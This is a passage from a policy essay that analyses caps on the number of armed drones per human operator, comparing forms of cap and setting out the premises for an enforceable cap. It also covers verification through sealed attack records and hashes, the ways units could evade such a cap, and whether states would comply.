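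An hourly limit also allows an operator to make all 28 decisions in the first five minutes, with less than 11 seconds for each.

### A minimum time per decision

Under the fifth form, the control station would keep the approval button locked until the operator had looked at the proposed attack for a minimum time. With a minimum of 90 seconds, an operator could approve at most 40 attacks an hour. The operator with twenty drones could keep all of them, but approving attacks at that rate would leave no time for anything else.

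The minimum time works best where an hourly average fails, because approving all ten attacks in the two-minute burst would take ten operators. It also removes the incentive to rush, since an operator who decides in five seconds still has to wait. Noel Sharkey's argument that people need time to deliberate about a target supports this kind of rule most directly.

The 90-second timer gives the operator time to check a proposal but doesn't ensure that the operator does so. Testers would still have to insert wrong proposals to find out whether operators were checking. The rule would also need to allow only one open proposal at a time. If an operator could open ten together, all ten timers would run out after 90 seconds, and the operator could approve the whole group in a few clicks. The same problem would arise with veto periods under management by exception, so each period would have to start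 only when the operator turned to that proposal.

A single minimum can't suit every target. Ninety seconds, for example, would be needlessly long when a tank is firing at friendly troops. Commanders would ask for an exception for such emergencies, but if it covered any threat to friendly troops, they could use it in most front-line attacks.

### The five forms compared

The table shows how many operators the twenty drones would need under each cap. The variable ratio used is the one for open country. In the second column, ten of the drones reach ten targets within two minutes and nothing else happens that hour. In the third, operators approve each proposal after five seconds.

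| Cap | 40 candidates spread over an hour | Ten targets within two minutes | 40 approvals of five seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten drones per operator | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Variable ratio | 2, plus 1 per attacking drone | 11 | 2, plus 1 per attacking drone |
| 70 percent utilization over an hour | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 28 decisions per operator per hour | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 90 seconds per decision, one at a time | 1 | 10 | Not possible |

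The choice of cap makes little difference when work comes at a steady pace and operators are careful, but it matters a great deal in the other two situations. The utilization and decision limits would allow one operator to handle the ten simultaneous targets with 12 seconds for each.

Drafters could combine the forms. A minimum of 90 seconds for each decision would prevent rushed approvals, and a maximum of 28 decisions an hour would leave up to 18 minutes for other work, though only four if the operator took two minutes over each target. Neither limit covers the work of keeping track of drones that have found nothing, so there would still be a reason to limit the number of drones. That limit could be fairly generous, because the other two would already protect the quality of attack decisions.

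## The argument for an enforceable cap, premise by premise

Whichever form of cap its supporters prefer, they need five premises:

1. Control over an attack requires a person who is able to attend to it.
2. Beyond some load, people lose that ability.
3. A number fixed in advance comes close enough to the point where they lose it.
4. Someone can check whether armed forces keep to the number.
5. States would have reason to keep to it, even though large numbers of drones are militarily valuable.

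If only the third premise is false, a general duty not to overload operators, like the one in the FAA's draft, would work better than a numerical cap. If the fourth or fifth is false, a cap could still be a sensible standing order, but rival states could not count on each other to follow it.

### Control requires someone who can attend to the attack

The laws of war make people responsible for telling soldiers from civilians and weighing the harm an attack may do. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) conclude from this that commanders must hold fire unless they have enough information to make these judgments without relying on the machine's assessment of the target. Taken literally, their standard would rule out most modern sensors, because it also forbids relying on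 software that processes the raw data. But it is hard to dispute a weaker version, that someone who has no time to look at a target cannot judge it.

Israel and other states replied in Geneva that people can make their judgments before launch. The United Kingdom warned that a narrow focus on responsibility at a single point could lead drafters to overlook other controls, according to the United Nations transcript. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) makes a similar argument about swarms, dividing control among the mission's purpose, its boundaries, the rules for escalation and later review. In *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, Musco Eklund (2020) found disagreement over whether operators must always be able to cancel an operation. She also concluded that nobody had yet defined human control well enough to base a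 regulation on it.

Pakistan gave the best reply to the argument about launch by distinguishing care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. Suppose a commander carefully establishes at noon that a valley contains only soldiers, then launches the drones. Refugees enter at 12:20, but the commander has no way to contact the drones. If a careful decision before launch were enough, the commander would have complied with the rule despite being unable to respond to the refugees' arrival.

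Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, concede part of the point about planning. When staff know a target in advance and can map it, people have already made the main decision, so it may be enough for someone to approve the software's selection before the attack. The premise is therefore strongest where nobody has seen the target before launch or where the facts may change before impact, and it gives little support for a tight limit on strikes against mapped bunkers in empty country.

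### Beyond some load, that ability fails

In the experiments, people who supervised more vehicles generally left more problems unattended and knew less about what their vehicles were doing. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, reports that automation has left operators of air-defense systems in service with little to do until they suddenly have to make a decision, often within a couple of seconds.

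A skeptic could reply that nobody has found the point at which people fail. Errors in one air traffic experiment rose steadily as people got busier, with no jump at 70 percent, and the OFFSET commanders were seldom overloaded when supervising about a hundred vehicles. The skeptic could add that better software will again raise the number one person can supervise. But hardly any of the experiments asked people to judge whether a target was lawful.

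All of this is true, but the premise doesn't require performance to collapse suddenly. Driving doesn't become dangerous at one particular speed either, and governments still set speed limits. Time also sets part of the limit, because an operator who needs 90 seconds for each judgment can make at most 40 an hour, however well the drones fly themselves. Software could shorten the judgment, for example by replaying the last ten minutes of video around a truck, but the operator would still need time to watch it. This is the best supported of the five premises, though it is uncertain where the limit lies.

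### A fixed number comes close enough

Experienced operators could monitor about five times as many aircraft as they could control on missions, so a single number would suit only one of the two jobs. Amoroso and Tamburrini think that any uniform rule about human control will be either too strict or too lax. They propose "if-then" rules that set one of five levels of control according to the mission, the place and the way the weapon works. At the two highest levels, a person chooses the target, alone or from the software's suggestions. At the third, software chooses the target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, a person can only veto the choice, and at the fifth, nobody is involved after launch. The two highest levels would be the default, and states would have to agree on every exception. A veto might be enough for a system that defends an occupied base against rockets. The fifth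 level would never be acceptable, and the use of a swarm would always count in favor of more control.

These rules contain no numbers, but they need some, because one person can formally "approve" attacks by three drones or by three hundred. The rules could limit the number of drones per operator according to the task, although each added category of task would give commanders another chance to misclassify an operation.

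Someone would have to find the numbers by testing. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper, calls human control a requirement but "not yet a validated interface." It recommends testing whether actual operators can override and abort, and warns that such a test is worthless unless their commands can reach the platform over the links available in the field. If a crew could manage ten drones with perfect radio contact but only four when half its messages fail, the legal limit should be four.

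Setting the cap too low is not always safer than setting it too high, because soldiers may die if no operator is available for their drones. On balance, the premise is weak for a single limit on the number of drones, but much stronger for a limit on the number of attack decisions or a minimum time for each, because those limits apply to the judgment that the cap is meant to protect.

### What an inspector could see

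Arms control has often counted objects. New START, for example, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, as *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) recounts. A cap on drones per operator would limit a ratio, so an inspector would have to look inside the control room to verify it.

| What the inspector examines | What it could show | How a unit could get around it |
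|---|---|---|
| Control stations | The number of consoles, and how many drones each can connect to | Seat one person at two consoles, or hide a second control room |
| Crew lists | Who was on duty, and with what training | List people who never made a decision |
| Software settings | The connection limit, and whether attacks need approval | Change the settings after the inspector leaves |
| Engagement logs | Who approved which attack, when, and after how long | Edit the log, or attack with drones that keep none |

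The sources are more useful together because they can be checked against each other. If each console can connect to ten drones and six operators were on duty, they could have supervised at most 60. If flight records show 75 drones in the air, either at least one of the figures is false or some of the drones had no supervisor.

Software settings are the weakest evidence. A limit of ten may be a single number in a configuration file, which a technician could raise to 100 and lower again before the next inspection. An update could also raise the ratio without changing the limit. If the new software treated five drones as one group and counted each group as one connection, an operator with ten connections would have fifty drones, with no visible change to the console or the drones.

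Gubrud and Altmann foresaw a similar problem with bans on autonomous weapons. A remotely controlled weapon with good sensors might become fully autonomous through a simple change in a software setting. They considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no such option, and expected states to find the attempt far too intrusive. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Altmann adds that a state could quickly upload a different version even after a successful inspection.

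To make software changes easier to detect, inspectors could record a *hash* of the approved program, a short code calculated from the file, as CSET's *AI Verification* describes. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. But inspectors can only test the file that is on the machine that day, and legitimate updates would change the hash too, so a force that updates its drones every few weeks would need inspections just as often. CSET also suggests looking for AI chips and finding out which subsystems they control. That may help to detect autonomy, but a unit could raise the number of drones per operator without adding a chip.

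Inspecting code would also meet political resistance. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the last day of the September session in Geneva that the group's report should not be read as requiring states to share source code, proprietary technology or training data.

### What sealed records could prove

Gubrud and Altmann propose a way around the problem. Instead of trying to establish beforehand what a weapon could do, a treaty organization would check afterward what it did:

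1. The control station saves a record of the moments before and during an attack. It includes the images the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands and the console, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A "glass box," a device whose design is open to everyone, stores a hash of this record and the time of the order.
3. Immediately after the attack, the station sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired.
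4. Inspectors collect the hashes at regular visits. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. If a question arises later, the organization asks for a record, calculates its hash again and compares the two.

A match proves that nobody has altered the record since the box stored its hash. The code on the weapon shows that the weapon was in contact with that console at the time of the attack, and the two timestamps show whether the order came before the shot. Operators would need a personal physical key to use the weapon. Verbruggen notes that the Aegis naval missile system already requires someone to insert a key before it can fire.

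Altmann expects the organization to wait months, though probably not much longer than a year, so that the records no longer help an enemy. It could ask about suspicious attacks or choose attacks at random. If 5 percent of a state's attacks broke the rule, a random sample of 60 records would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation, whether the state had made a thousand attacks or a hundred thousand.

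The scheme was meant to show that a person ordered each attack, so it would need additions to enforce a cap. A minimum time per decision would be the easiest to check. Ten orders from one console within 50 seconds would break a 90-second minimum, and inspectors could see this from the recorded times alone. A limit on decisions per hour would also count proposals that the operator rejects, so the scheme would have to start recording those. A limit on the number of drones would require an entry whenever an operator took over a drone or handed it on, even if the drone never fired.

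These extra entries would be short, such as "operator 12 took control of drone 7," so anyone who obtained the hash could try every combination of operator and drone until one matched. To prevent this, the station would have to add a long random number to each entry before calculating the hash, which is ordinary cryptography. The times are a harder problem. Gubrud and Altmann write that a leak of the organization's database would reveal only "strings of gibberish," but readable times would show an enemy how often each console had attacked. The station could seal the times as well, but then inspectors would not notice the ten orders in 50 seconds until the state opened its records.

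A sealed record may also be false from the start. A unit could put an absent colleague's key into the console, or film an operator's hands while software made the choice. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Deleted entries are easier to catch, because removing one breaks the chain if every hash also covers the one before it. The chain would not reveal an attack by a drone that never had a glass box.

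Gubrud and Altmann would therefore register every remotely operated weapon. Registration is realistic for a fleet of Reapers, but much less so for Russia and Ukraine, which have each built and fielded more than a million drones. Many of these drones also destroy themselves when they attack, which would destroy the glass box too. Altmann suggests that such a drone could send its data to the control station just before impact. But the data would not arrive if enemy jamming had broken the link, and a force with something to hide could blame jamming for any missing record. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for self-destructing weapons still need work, and that researchers have yet to study cheating systematically.

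States under nuclear inspection also have a strong incentive to cheat, by tampering with the measuring equipment. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* describes authenticating such equipment, or making sure that nobody has altered it, as an open problem. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes digital "warhead passports" that would let a state prove compliance without revealing its secrets. This approach may be harder to apply to small attack drones, because a drone may last for only one flight, while a warhead may sit in storage for years.

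Designers can at least build record-keeping into a swarm. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026), software cannot release a mission until a person has authorized it. Each authorization applies to one particular threat and stays attached to the record. In normal operation, such a system would produce most of the evidence an inspector needs, but the state would have to choose to buy it.

### Clues from outside the control room

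Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests that investigators also examine drones that crash or that the enemy shoots down. A drone that seems unable to receive commands probably operated by itself, while one without an AI chip probably did not. Under a treaty that required glass boxes, a wrecked drone designed without one would be evidence of a violation. Encryption and self-destruct devices can defeat this analysis, especially on advanced military drones.

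The way the drones fly is another clue. Altmann mentions a swarm that splits into more independent groups than any realistic number of operators could direct. Kallenborn cautions that drones on pre-programmed routes can look much like a coordinated mass, so observers would have to see whether the drones reacted to events. Counting the drones can help too. If a state had declared 50 operators in a region and observers counted 2,000 drones in the air at once, either someone was supervising at least 40 or some drones had no supervisor. This calculation requires an honest declaration but no access to the control room.

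According to Altmann, a US commission on AI and national security concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable." That is about right for verifying a weapon's capabilities, but too pessimistic for verifying how it was used. A cooperating state could probably prove how its operators made attack decisions with large, registered drones. Nobody has shown how to verify the ratio of drones to operators for cheap, single-use drones in a war where anyone can blame missing data on jamming.

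### Enforcement by treaty and at home

A treaty would need an organization with the right to see the records, and the history of such rights is mixed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe had verification measures similar to those for nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, and states have violated it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections," but none has ever been carried out, perhaps because requesting one means accusing another state. An organization could check the records of randomly chosen drone attacks without accusing anyone.

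Hardware could in principle enforce the limit directly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses secure devices inside military systems that either verify compliance or enforce it. If the device only verifies, a state can stop cooperating at any moment. A device that enforced a cap of ten would block an eleventh drone from connecting. The paper leaves open whether arms control commitments can be turned into rules that a machine can check, but "no more than ten" is far easier to program than "appropriate human judgment." Still, few governments would go to war with a limit on their weapons that they could not remove.

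A state can do a lot by itself, and could start with the legal review of new weapons. According to Verbruggen, international law requires this review while a weapon is still being studied or developed. A reviewer could approve a swarm for ten drones per operator and demand a new review for any update that raised the number or replaced operator approval with an operator veto. States would not all reach the same figure. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, insisted in Geneva that each state conducts its reviews according to its own obligations.

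Procurement gives a government more leverage, because it can withhold payment. A contract could require the station to block an eleventh drone, keep sealed records and pass a test with real crews. But officials who follow the standard American paperwork may not ask for this. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) compares a flight-planning program with a targeting system that both go through the Pentagon's process for buying software. Users of the targeting system must supervise uncertain recommendations, notice unusual conditions and be able to override the system, but the standard documents don't clearly include these requirements. A program office could therefore follow the process and still buy a swarm that its operators cannot supervise.

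Rules of engagement are the fastest way to impose a cap. A commander could order that nobody may supervise a second drone during an attack, but could withdraw the order just as quickly, and outsiders might never hear of either decision. National law would be more durable. Gubrud and Altmann want it to penalize autonomous attacks and to require soldiers to refuse to take part in them and to report violations.

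A government's own inspectors can see source code, crew lists and video that no foreign inspector would get, but domestic enforcement gives the government no way to convince anyone abroad that it is keeping to the cap. Altmann suggests a first step that needs no treaty. A trusted intermediary would hold hashes of the recordings and could later confirm that a recording is authentic. A state could adopt a cap now, seal its records, and decide after a disputed strike whether to open them.

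### Whether states would comply

States regularly respect some weapons bans that have no compliance measures. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, blinding lasers, and fragments that X-rays cannot detect. A state that accepted checks on its drones could refute false accusations and press others to comply. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that in a country whose military is largely based on AI, whoever controls the AI effectively controls the country. A government might therefore want reliable proof of who is commanding its drones even if it had no rivals to reassure.

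But an army may need large numbers of drones to win a war, whereas it can do without dumdum bullets. Kallenborn explains that a mass of drones can get past defenses even if most are shot down, or can use up the enemy's interceptors. With 1,000 drones in the air, a cap of ten per operator requires 100 operators at a time, or 300 for three shifts a day. At one operator per 200 drones, 15 people could cover all three shifts. Ukraine, which adopted swarm software partly because it was short of pilots, would have an obvious reason to refuse a cap.

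In another working paper, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann expect the risk of exposure to outweigh "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits." The benefits of drones that need fewer people are no longer hypothetical. In April 2024, Altmann still thought a preventive ban on autonomous weapons was possible because armed forces did not yet depend on weapons that search an area for targets, but he warned that this might change within a few years. By September 2025, Ukrainian units were already using swarm software routinely.

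The form of the cap affects how much mass a state would have to give up. A limit on attack decisions would still let one person launch hundreds of scouts, jammers and decoys, or send many drones against bunkers that staff had vetted. It would mainly restrict simultaneous attacks on targets that the drones had just found. Reciprocity could also help, since each side could drop its own restrictions if the other cheated. That threat may deter cheating in peacetime, but it means little to an army that is already losing because it has too few operators. States might well keep to a cap in limited wars and operations with allies, but the premise is probably false in a war for national survival.

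### A reward for removing the supervisor

A rule that limited only supervised drones would let a unit comply by disconnecting the operator, and the unit might lose nothing by doing so. According to Bode, most loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they dive into a target, appear to have a latent ability to attack without human authorization. The Turkish manufacturer STM advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" for its Kargu-2. After a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the drone autonomously, STM said that an operator fully performs the drone's missions. Drones that don't depend on a link to an operator are already harder to jam, and a cap that covered only supervised drones would add a legal reason to disconnect the operator.

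Drafters could instead set a minimum crew size, as American nuclear rules do. The rule could require at least one operator with a working link for every ten armed drones in flight, and require any drone that loses its link to disengage.

As long as some states reject such a requirement, the objection is very strong against a treaty that limits only supervised drones, because it could lead to more unsupervised attacks. The objection is much weaker against a domestic cap, because a government can use one order to limit the number of drones per operator and forbid unsupervised attacks.

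### A low ratio that means little

An operator who supervises a single drone and approves every proposal after two seconds would comply with any cap. Bode argues that keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee good control, and that decades of practice with automated weapons have made a reduced form of control seem appropriate. A cap could reinforce that impression by giving officials a reassuring figure to quote, such as "never more than three drones per operator", even though the figure doesn't account for automation bias or what the operator can see.

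A cap can protect the time operators need to make a judgment, but it can't make them use it. The sealed records would help show whether they did, because they preserve what was on the screen and when the operator gave the order. Inspectors could use them to identify operators who approved everything within seconds and displays that made checking impossible. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* observes that operators cannot meaningfully override a decision they cannot inspect. If the screen shows only the label "enemy vehicle," more time won't help the operator check it.

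The right number also depends on what the operator is there to do. Bode lists several proposed purposes, including accountability, correcting the system's mistakes, stopping it in an emergency and slowing decisions down. An officer could accept responsibility for 200 drones by signing an order, but might be able to catch the software's mistakes on only three. A government that announced a cap without stating the operator's purpose could defend almost any number.
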